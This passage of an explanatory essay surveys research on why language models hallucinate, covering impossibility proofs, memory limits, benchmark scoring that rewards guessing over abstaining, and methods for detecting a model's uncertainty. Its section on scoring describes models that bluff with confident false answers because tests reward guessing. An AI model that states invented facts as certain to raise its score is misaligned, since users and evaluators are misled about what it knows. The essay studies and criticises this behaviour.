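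This rebuttal works, but it gives developers little reassurance. The proof uses a "Rote Memorizer", which stores every question it has seen with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. It would need about 4 × 10^28 entries to cover every possible 20-character question written with 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues show that huge data requirements are unavoidable without assumptions about the structure of language. They do not recommend the method, and they expect practical systems to need less data because language does have structure.

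The formal definition counts the empty string as an error, but by the ordinary meaning of hallucination it is an abstention. A Rote Memorizer with correct data would therefore never state a falsehood.

### What abstention costs in theory

Xu and colleagues briefly discuss abstention. They say a model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers an unseen question, their argument applies to that answer and the model hallucinates "in some formal world". The answer could still be true in the actual world, however.

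Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, gives a more useful result for systems that can answer "Yes", "No" or "Abstain". Such a system can always avoid false answers by abstaining, so he asks how many questions it can answer without risking one. His example is the question of whether a given sentence is provable in a consistent formal theory that is strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Some sentences are provable, some are refutable (the theory proves their negation), and some are neither.

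Suppose a program always replied in finite time, with "Yes" for every provable sentence and "No" for every refutable one. The sentences that got a "Yes" would form a computable set containing all the provable sentences and none of the refutable ones. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists. A program that never answers falsely must therefore abstain on infinitely many sentences that the theory settles. If it abstained on only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand and produce the program just shown to be impossible.

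This is a real drawback of abstention, but it applies to a special kind of question. Imamura notes that it doesn't apply to some theories, including arithmetic with addition alone, because an algorithm can settle every sentence in them. He also says that the theorem gives no estimate of hallucination rates in deployed models. The theorem does show that a model can avoid false answers even in the hardest domains if it is allowed to leave some questions unanswered.

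### Breadth against validity

Another group of proofs concerns producing new sentences rather than giving right answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, which one can think of as the set of true statements. The adversary secretly picks a language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually revealing all of them. After each string, the algorithm must produce a new one that belongs to the language. It gets no feedback on whether it was right. It wins if it makes no more mistakes after some finite point.

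Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result is surprising because earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that an algorithm usually can't work out which language the adversary has picked. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how the algorithm works. The algorithm keeps candidates that contain every string seen so far and arranges them so that each lies inside the one before. It then takes its output from the innermost candidate it has reached. After enough examples, the true language is in this sequence and every later candidate lies inside it, so the output is valid.

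The algorithm never needs to identify the true candidate, but it may produce only a narrow part of the language. For example, suppose the language is either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or only those from some lowest number upwards. If the algorithm's examples so far go down to −40, it can safely produce 41, but −41 may be invalid, because −40 might be the lowest number in the language. The algorithm can avoid mistakes by never going below the lowest number in its examples, but if the language is all whole numbers, it will then always leave out infinitely many valid ones.

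In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that this conflict is common. They say a model has breadth if, with enough training data, it can produce every string of the language that it has not yet seen. For most collections of candidate languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can both have breadth and avoid invalid strings. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently studied the same trade-off.

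Kalavasis and colleagues provide the best reply to their own impossibility result, which assumes that the model sees only valid strings, as in pre-training. If it also sees strings labelled as invalid, both goals become possible for every countable collection. In the example with whole numbers, someone would tell the algorithm that −41 does not belong, and it would stop there. They suggest that feedback in post-training can play this role. This gives some support to Sutskever, though the theorem requires correct labels and does not establish how many a real model would need.

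Full breadth is also a strict requirement, and later work shows how much of the language an algorithm can produce without meeting it. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that an algorithm can stay valid and still produce at least half of the language, measured by density, and that no algorithm can guarantee more. The limit is a half because the algorithm gets no credit for strings that the adversary reveals first, so it is partly a limit on novelty. If the adversary reveals only a fraction of the language, the guarantee falls to half that fraction, and *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) achieves the same guarantee with a simpler algorithm.

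Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study what an algorithm gains if it may make mistakes forever at a limited rate. Tolerating such mistakes makes generation possible for some uncountable collections (those too large to list) where it otherwise isn't, but for others an adversary can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a single correct string. They also point out that a low error rate can mislead, because an algorithm that keeps repeating a few true strings can have a small share of wrong outputs even though most of the *different* strings it produces are false.

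For someone who asks a chatbot a question, a loss of breadth mostly means that the model leaves out some true things, which is a drawback but not hallucination. These proofs matter most to people who want a model to be wide-ranging and inventive without ever being wrong.

### Limited memory

Amr Awadallah, the head of the AI company Vectara, told Scientific American that models hallucinate because they train on far more data than they can store and fill the gaps with inventions. Limited storage explains why a model lacks some facts, but not why it invents them instead of answering "I don't know". *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that, in an idealised setting, inventing facts is the best use of limited memory.

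They consider facts without any pattern, such as phone numbers. The model has to give every plausible claim a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is in the training data. All other claims count as false, so the model never has to guess about facts it hasn't seen. This removes the source of error in Kalai and Vempala's proof, which derives a minimum rate of hallucination from facts that appear only once in the training data. The penalty is logarithmic, as in pre-training: −log *x* for confidence *x* in a fact, and −log(1 − *x*) for the same confidence in a falsehood.

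Guo and Li show that a model with too little memory has only one optimal strategy. It gives every fact the same high confidence and most falsehoods zero, but it gives the remaining share of falsehoods, *q*, exactly the same confidence as the facts. Forgetting some facts, or being moderately unsure about all of them, would be worse. The optimal strategy resembles checking a claim against a short fingerprint of each stored fact, where every fact matches but so does an occasional falsehood. No confidence threshold can separate these falsehoods from the facts, because any threshold that rejects them also rejects every fact.

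If a model is to mistake only a fraction *q* of falsehoods for facts, it requires log2(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact. With 2 bits per fact, it mistakes a quarter of falsehoods for facts. Reducing this to 1% takes 6.6 bits, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 20 bits.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), which they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings confidence in the same high range as the true ones. In the model with one parameter per fact, the pattern was within about 12% of the theoretical optimum, measured in bits. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pre-trained language model, on 10,000 facts, either random ID numbers or real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books). Those runs came within 14–22% of the optimum. Pre-training made learning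 faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and error.

This is the most informative of the proofs, because it shows how the errors depend on something that developers can change. It also supports a counterargument, since each extra bit stored per fact halves the share of falsehoods that pass. Suppose someone asks for a birthday that the model never learned, and each of the 365 dates has an independent chance *q* of looking like a fact. At least one false date will pass about 97% of the time if *q* is 1%, but only about 0.04% of the time if *q* is one in a million. Reaching one in a million takes about 20 bits per fact, so storing a billion facts would take 2.5 gigabytes, which is not much for a large model.

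Guo and Li argue that training usually uses a model's parameters for grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge rather than for random facts, because structured knowledge reduces the training loss more. Their small models stored about 2 bits per parameter, but fine-tuning Qwen stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter.

A model that can abstain needs less memory. If it may reject half of the true facts, keeping *q* at 1% takes about 2.3 bits per fact instead of 6.6. But as the number of plausible falsehoods grows without limit, a model with finite memory can reject all of them only by rejecting every fact too. Guo and Li point to retrieval as a way around this constraint, because it lets the model consult facts stored outside its parameters.

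Their result is compatible with calibration. Suppose true and false claims are equally common in a test and *q* is a quarter. For every 100 facts that get the highest score, 25 falsehoods get it too, so that score is 80%, and 80% of the claims that get it are true. The model's confidence is accurate on average, although the model can't tell which of those claims are false.

### What the arguments rule out

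The table shows how each argument applies to the things people mean by "solved," assuming the model does not abstain on everything.

| Argument | No falsehoods at all | Rare enough for the job | No more than a competent person | No surer than it has reason to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the world | Ruled out, if the premise is true | Doubtful for jobs where errors are hard to spot | Doubtful, but the argument gives no rate | Doubtful, if the model has nothing to check against |
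| Compounding errors | Ruled out for a model that can't correct itself | Ruled out for long answers, under the same condition | Not ruled out, as people also make more errors in longer work | Not ruled out |
| Diagonal proof | Ruled out only if the model must answer every question in every possible world | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Abstention and undecidable questions | Possible, but some answerable questions go unanswered | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
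| Breadth against validity | Possible with limited breadth, or with labelled falsehoods | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Limited memory | Ruled out for patternless facts in an unlimited set of claims, without outside storage | Not ruled out, but has a price in memory | Not ruled out | Possible on average, though some falsehoods score as high as facts |

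## The case that models guess because guessing is rewarded

The proofs about computability, breadth and memory don't explain why a chatbot that is free to say "I don't know" so often makes up a date instead. In September 2025, an explanation came from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI and one, Santosh Vempala, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They argue that pre-training produces errors for ordinary statistical reasons, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training should remove these errors, but in their view models keep guessing because developers judge them by tests on which guessing scores better than admitting ignorance.

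Like Bender, they expect a base model to make things up, and like Sutskever, they think later training can stop it. They think the obstacle is how models are scored, and that more feedback won't help much if a model that guesses when unsure keeps scoring higher than one that answers "I don't know."

### Judging statements and making them

People usually find it easier to recognise a true statement than to produce one, and Kalai and colleagues prove a formal version of this. To write only valid text, a model must in effect classify everything it might write as valid or invalid. If it would often misclassify text, it will also write falsehoods.

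They measure the ability to judge with an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half its items are real text, which they assume to be true, and half are plausible errors picked at random, so tossing a coin gets 50% wrong. Any language model can take the test. It accepts an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the model accepts a date only if its probability is above 1 in 364. The bound is

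*e* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

- *e* is the error rate of the model's own writing, meaning the probability that a text it generates is false.
- *m* is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misjudges.
- *V*/*E* is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.
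- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output clears the 1/*E* threshold and how often real text does.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model wrongly accepts every false text above it. Half the test is spread evenly over the errors, so each of these texts makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test. The model writes each one with probability greater than 1/*E*, so each adds at least twice as much to *e* as to *m*.

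Below the threshold, the model's mistakes are the true texts it rejects. Real text is half the test, so the share of real text that falls below the threshold is twice the error rate from these rejections. If δ is zero, the model's own output falls below the threshold as often as real text does. Very little of that output can be valid, because the model gives each valid text there a probability of 1/*E* or less, for a total of at most *V*/*E*. The rest must be errors.

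Suppose the training sample happened to leave out someone's birthday, although the kind of text it came from always gives the date when the question arises. Three models with no information about the date would fare like this:

| Model's behaviour | Items misjudged (*m*) | δ | Minimum error from the bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
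| Always answers "3 July" (wrong) | 50.1% | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its probability evenly. The other two models are so badly miscalibrated that the theorem doesn't constrain their error rates, and one is always wrong while the other is never wrong. A model with no information must therefore give up this kind of calibration to avoid errors, but giving it up doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid them.

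### Why pre-training keeps δ small

The theorem would matter little if real models had a large δ, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training pushes it towards zero. Suppose real text clears the threshold 60% of the time and the model's output only 50%. The training loss would fall if we multiplied the probability of every text above the threshold by a number slightly greater than 1 and shrank the rest to keep the total at 100%. They show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier. Training that keeps reducing the loss will therefore push δ towards zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment.

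A small δ is a low standard, since a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. As evidence that base models are calibrated, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. The plots fit the argument but don't test it directly, because they cover only the choice between the letters A to D, while the theorem is about whole texts.

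The proof doesn't depend on the transformer or on predicting one word at a time. The same bound would apply to a model with a different architecture if its developers trained it to match the distribution of text. LeCun's proposed change of architecture would therefore avoid the bound only if the training objective changed too.

### Which errors to expect

The bound links writing statements to judging them, so whatever makes true statements hard to distinguish from false ones also makes a model write false ones. Because spelling follows patterns, a model can distinguish "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely misspells words.

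Counting letters follows a pattern too, but some models represent it badly. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out step by step and reliably counts one D. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that a better model can remove such errors.

An older and simpler example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities for the next word in each. If the two prompts are equally common and the model must complete them with either "her mind" or "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time.

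Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues give the example of an algorithm trained on millions of pet photographs. It can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors however advanced it is. Models rarely get frequently repeated facts wrong, such as the title of Einstein's dissertation, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different title for Kalai's dissertation.

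### One-off facts

In their earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala estimated how many errors to expect on facts without a pattern. They used a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates how much is missing from a record from the share of entries that appear only once. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in the record. Turing's estimate is that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species the birdwatcher hasn't recorded yet.

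Suppose the training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model states birthdays for such people about as often as the text does, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. So about 20% of its birthday statements should be false, or more if it has other weaknesses.

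The model may well get the one-off facts themselves right, and the bound still applies. To show that the bound is close to the best possible, Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every fact it has seen, including the one-offs, and guesses only about people the text left out. Its error rate is still about 20%.

The formal version, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts several corrections from the one-off share *s*:

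*e* ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for chance in the sample. With 1,000 examples it comes to 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is only a rule of thumb. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion.

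The 2025 version also covers prompts and "I don't know" responses, which the earlier one left out. Admissions of ignorance in the training text help less than one might hope, because the memorising algorithm abstains on each question only as often as the text does, and people who write about a birthday mostly know it. When someone does write "I don't know", it reflects gaps in that person's knowledge, which have little to do with the gaps in the model's training.

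There are three reasons not to read the 20% as a forecast for chatbots. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the 2023 framework, notes that the framework has no independent notion of truth and treats as fact any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in this sense if it writes a true sentence that is absent from Wikipedia. Users also ask about different things than people write about. Kalai and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to assume that prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution, and they expect more errors when the distributions differ. Most importantly, the bound applies to base models, which hardly anyone uses directly.

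### Why they call hallucination avoidable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that looks up some answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. It escapes the bound because it abstains far more often than human writers do, which makes it badly miscalibrated as a model of text.

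This refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, as does the Rote Memorizer of Suzuki and colleagues. But it doesn't show whether a model can write essays and hold conversations while staying within what it knows. The database system doesn't have to judge how sure it is, because it can check whether a question is on its list, and a chatbot has no such list to check.

Kalai and colleagues reply, in OpenAI's summary, that recognizing one's limits can take less ability than answering correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can safely decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example is fair, but most useful models are like the second one. Kalai and colleagues also argue that higher accuracy alone can't end hallucination, because some questions have no available answer, which leaves a model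 to abstain or invent one.

### What a guess is worth

The second half of the argument is that a test's scoring can reward guessing. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining scores higher.

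If wrong answers aren't penalized, abstaining is never the best choice, just as in the simplest training on checked answers. For example, two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The guessing model wins by 64 to 60, although it has made 36 false statements and the abstaining model none. If each error subtracted a point, the abstaining model would win by 60 to 28.

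A test designer can choose the penalty to set the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance of being right and *k* the penalty for an error. The average score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). For this break-even point to equal a chosen threshold *t*, the penalty must be

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The table shows the average score for answering at four levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

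| Threshold *t* | Penalty *k* | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this is an error, because a penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%. The rewards that Kang and colleagues used correspond to a threshold of 60%.

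Kalai and colleagues mention Indian entrance exams that use or have used negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers, and American tests such as the SAT that once did. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question, with an instruction such as "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the penalty. If the threshold is not stated, a model that answers rarely and one that answers often will each score best under some penalties, and developers can dispute the choice of penalty. If it is stated, one model can score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

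They call this ability behavioural calibration. A researcher can check it by asking the same questions at different confidence thresholds, such as 50%, 75% and 90%. As the threshold rises, a behaviourally calibrated model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of those answers right. The model never has to state a probability, which avoids sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

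The scheme works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. If a model is 90% confident in its answers but right 60% of the time, it will keep answering at a threshold of 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### What the tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined how ten popular benchmarks score answers. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and SWE-bench, where a model has to repair software. On SWE-bench, a model that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken repair.

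The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Even there, judging by the grading guide, an admission of ignorance may score below a fair reply that contains some hallucinations. Several of the other benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, and it may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

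Ten benchmarks is a small sample, though these were prominent ones in 2025. The survey shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but not how much of models' guessing comes from that scoring.

The comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA illustrates what accuracy conceals. As the earlier figures showed, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than the newer model but far more wrong ones. The effect of a penalty on the ranking is easy to calculate:

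| Penalty per error | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.04 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

A penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to put the newer model ahead of o4-mini. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone willing to accept answers that are almost certainly wrong. The newer model isn't cautious enough either. When it answers, it is right about 46% of the time, so with a penalty of one point it would score less than a model that always abstained.

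This comparison shows that a developer may have to give up only a little accuracy to greatly reduce false statements. It does not isolate the effect of scoring, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Whether new scoring would change developers' behaviour

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucination, but argue that they motivate developers to build models that guess. Developers may use the same right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in training, which would directly teach the model to guess. Or they may train several versions and release the one that scores best on leaderboards.

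The SimpleQA figures are some evidence against the second explanation. OpenAI built a model that declined half the questions while the accuracy leaderboards were still in place, and it lost 2 points of accuracy by doing so. A developer that wants fewer false statements evidently doesn't have to wait for the benchmarks to change. But 2 points can decide which model comes first on a leaderboard, and the loss may be larger on tests where guesses succeed more often, such as multiple-choice tests with four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

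Tests for hallucination have existed for years without displacing the mainstream tests. Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, according to which these benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". They conclude that adding more of them won't be enough and that the scoring of mainstream tests must change. AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is a separate test of the kind they consider insufficient. Their proposal requires many benchmark designers to cooperate, though none gains much by going first. An exam can also drop negative marking after adopting it, as the SAT did.

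Another risk is that developers will meet the new standard only in tests. Ordinary users don't begin a question with a confidence threshold and a penalty, so a model could learn to be careful when the prompt contains such an instruction and guess when it doesn't. Developers could put a threshold in the hidden instructions that come with every conversation, but researchers would still have to check whether the caution carries over to long answers. A biography can contain 30 claims, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which ones the model should have left out.

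Even with these difficulties, changing the scoring seems worthwhile. It is cheap, and it would at least stop good marks from hiding bad behaviour.

### Whether users would accept frequent abstention

A more serious objection is that users may prefer a model that guesses. Someone who asked 100 questions like those on SimpleQA would get 99 answers from o4-mini and 48 from gpt-5-thinking-mini. The user notices every refusal at once but usually can't spot a false date without looking it up. To a user who doesn't check, o4-mini therefore seems about twice as helpful, even though it gives almost three times as many false answers. If customers choose chatbots on such impressions, companies have a reason to encourage guessing no matter how benchmarks change.

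The strength of this objection depends partly on the questions. A model rarely needs to abstain on facts that appear thousands of times in its training text, so refusals should be rarer in everyday use than on a test of hard questions. Search also helps, because the model can look up some facts it hasn't learned, but a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

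A model can also be honest without refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs tend to be too specific, such as "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would do. A model that knows only the season could give the season, offer its best guess with a warning, or ask for more information. Users would probably tolerate these replies better than "I don't know", but a chatbot that hedges everything soon becomes tiresome, and its warnings stop being informative.

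The penalty formula can also describe what a user wants. Someone trying to remember a film title will recognise the right one, so a wrong suggestion does little harm. If it does a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 20% sure. A nurse checking a dose might think one wrong answer as bad as 99 right ones are good, so the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. No single rate of abstention would suit both. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the likely harm but consider it impractical to work out for each application. That is a good reason to use round numbers in a benchmark, but a company that sells a chatbot to nurses still has to choose a penalty.

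### Errors that don't come from a gap in knowledge

A remedy based on abstention assumes that the model is unsure when it is wrong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models also err when they have the relevant facts. They wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models which scientist the text described. They also asked the models about the facts separately, without access to search.

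In one of their examples, a model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The model may answer "Einstein" because he is so closely associated with special relativity, even though the description excludes him.

Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models could choose only between the two names. The models made many errors even though they answered separate questions about the same facts correctly, so in those cases they had the knowledge but failed to use it.

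In another test, Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions about everyday situations in which the tempting option can't work. For example, if a car wash is 50 metres away, a model may recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of the questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. Advice to walk to a car wash is closer to a reasoning error than to an invented birthday, so not everyone would call it a hallucination.

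Hu and colleagues explain both results by how often associations appeared in the pre-training text. In their mathematical model, a prompt activates a correct association and a misleading one, and the misleading one determines the answer if it was sufficiently more common in that text. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two, which comes close to assuming that the language model ignores the decisive fact. They defend this assumption as a description of cases where the two cues rarely appeared together in training. The large differences between language models suggest that better training can overcome the problem much of the time.

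These findings don't contradict the bound. Kalai and colleagues list poor models and unusual prompts among the causes of error, and their example of an unusual prompt, whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, resembles the car wash example. But the findings do limit how much penalties can reduce errors by getting models to abstain. If a model assigns 90% probability to "Einstein", then at a threshold of 75% its expected score for answering is 0.6 points, so it will answer. Guo and Li's result raises a similar difficulty, because some falsehoods score as high as facts.

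Hu and colleagues made the models choose one of two options, so the error rates don't measure how often a model would have abstained if it could. Some wrong answers may have been hesitant guesses, which a penalty could discourage, and others may have come with full confidence. Telling them apart requires measuring how sure a model is when it is wrong.

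## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

Sutskever's forecast and the proposal to penalise wrong answers both assume that a model's internal state is different when it recalls a fact than when it makes one up. Researchers have looked for this difference by questioning models about their own answers, checking whether their answers to a repeated question agree, and measuring activity inside the network. Each method finds a difference, but none cleanly separates right answers from wrong ones.

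Most of these studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model that was 3% confident in every right answer and 2% in every wrong one would score 1 despite being badly calibrated.

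The table uses these numbers to estimate how many wrong answers a model would withhold if a developer set its threshold for answering so that it withheld a tenth of its right answers. The estimate assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 18% |
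| 0.7 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 70% |

Even an AUROC of 0.9, which sounds impressive, would let nearly a third of the errors through.

### Asking the model about its own answers

The simplest method is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The model answered a question, then was shown the question and its answer and had to label the answer "True" or "False". The researchers used the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True), as a measure of its confidence.

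This confidence was poorly calibrated and typically stayed near 50% when the model had no examples to follow, but it became reasonably well calibrated with 20 solved examples in the prompt. On tasks ranging from trivia to programming, answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers.

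The models judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own. This is probably because a model tends to write answers that it would also rate as plausible, so its own mistakes are the hardest for it to detect.

Kadavath and colleagues found that language models were well calibrated when they chose among lettered options. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model can be good at judging which of four answers is most likely without being good at judging whether any of them is right. The GPT-4 plots that Kalai and colleagues use as evidence of calibration measure only the first ability.

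Judging whether it can answer a question before trying would be more useful to a model for abstention. To train this ability, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained the model to predict that share from the question alone, using an additional output. They call the prediction P(IK), for "I know". The table shows its AUROC after training on trivia only, and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code together. Neither training set included the school maths problems.

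| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python code | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The model's training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but barely to story completion, where it gave nearly everything a low confidence score. Its confidence percentages transferred worse than its ranking of questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly. The trivia-trained models were mostly underconfident on new tasks, and broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence on school maths. If a developer set a confidence threshold using one subject, the model could therefore decline to answer far too often or far too rarely on another.

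It is also unclear how much of this is self-knowledge, because a model could predict its results fairly well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design trained on different text. Only the first model was right on 650 trivia questions, and only the second was right on another 826. If P(IK) measured what each model itself knew, it should have been much higher on that model's own questions, but it averaged about 47% on those and 41% on the other model's.

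P(IK) reflects some self-knowledge, but much of it seems to reflect how hard the question is in general. That is still useful, since models make more errors on hard questions. But a model that relied on difficulty alone would decline obscure questions it could answer and attempt easy ones it couldn't.

There is better evidence that P(IK) responds to the information available to the model. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model put its chance of knowing the answer at 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt also contained a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although nobody had trained the model to take documents into account.

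### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test that doesn't require the model to report its confidence.

The model first answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The last step is to measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

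entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of the answers that fall in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The standard version calculates *p* from the probabilities that the model gave to its answers, but simply counting them works about as well. The counts in this example are invented:

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which country has fado as its national music? | Portugal (10) | 0 |
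| What does the drug sotorasib target? | KRAS G12C (6), KRAS G12D (4) | 0.67 |
| When is this little-known person's birthday? | 3 July (4), 15 June (3), 1 January (2), 30 September (1) | 1.28 |
| A question with a widely repeated false answer | The same false answer (10) | 0 |

For the drug, the calculation is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. The method works because it groups answers by meaning. If each wording counted as a separate answer, ten ways of saying "Portugal" would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3, the highest possible value for ten answers.

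Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. Semantic entropy's score varied little between models. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for today's much larger models.

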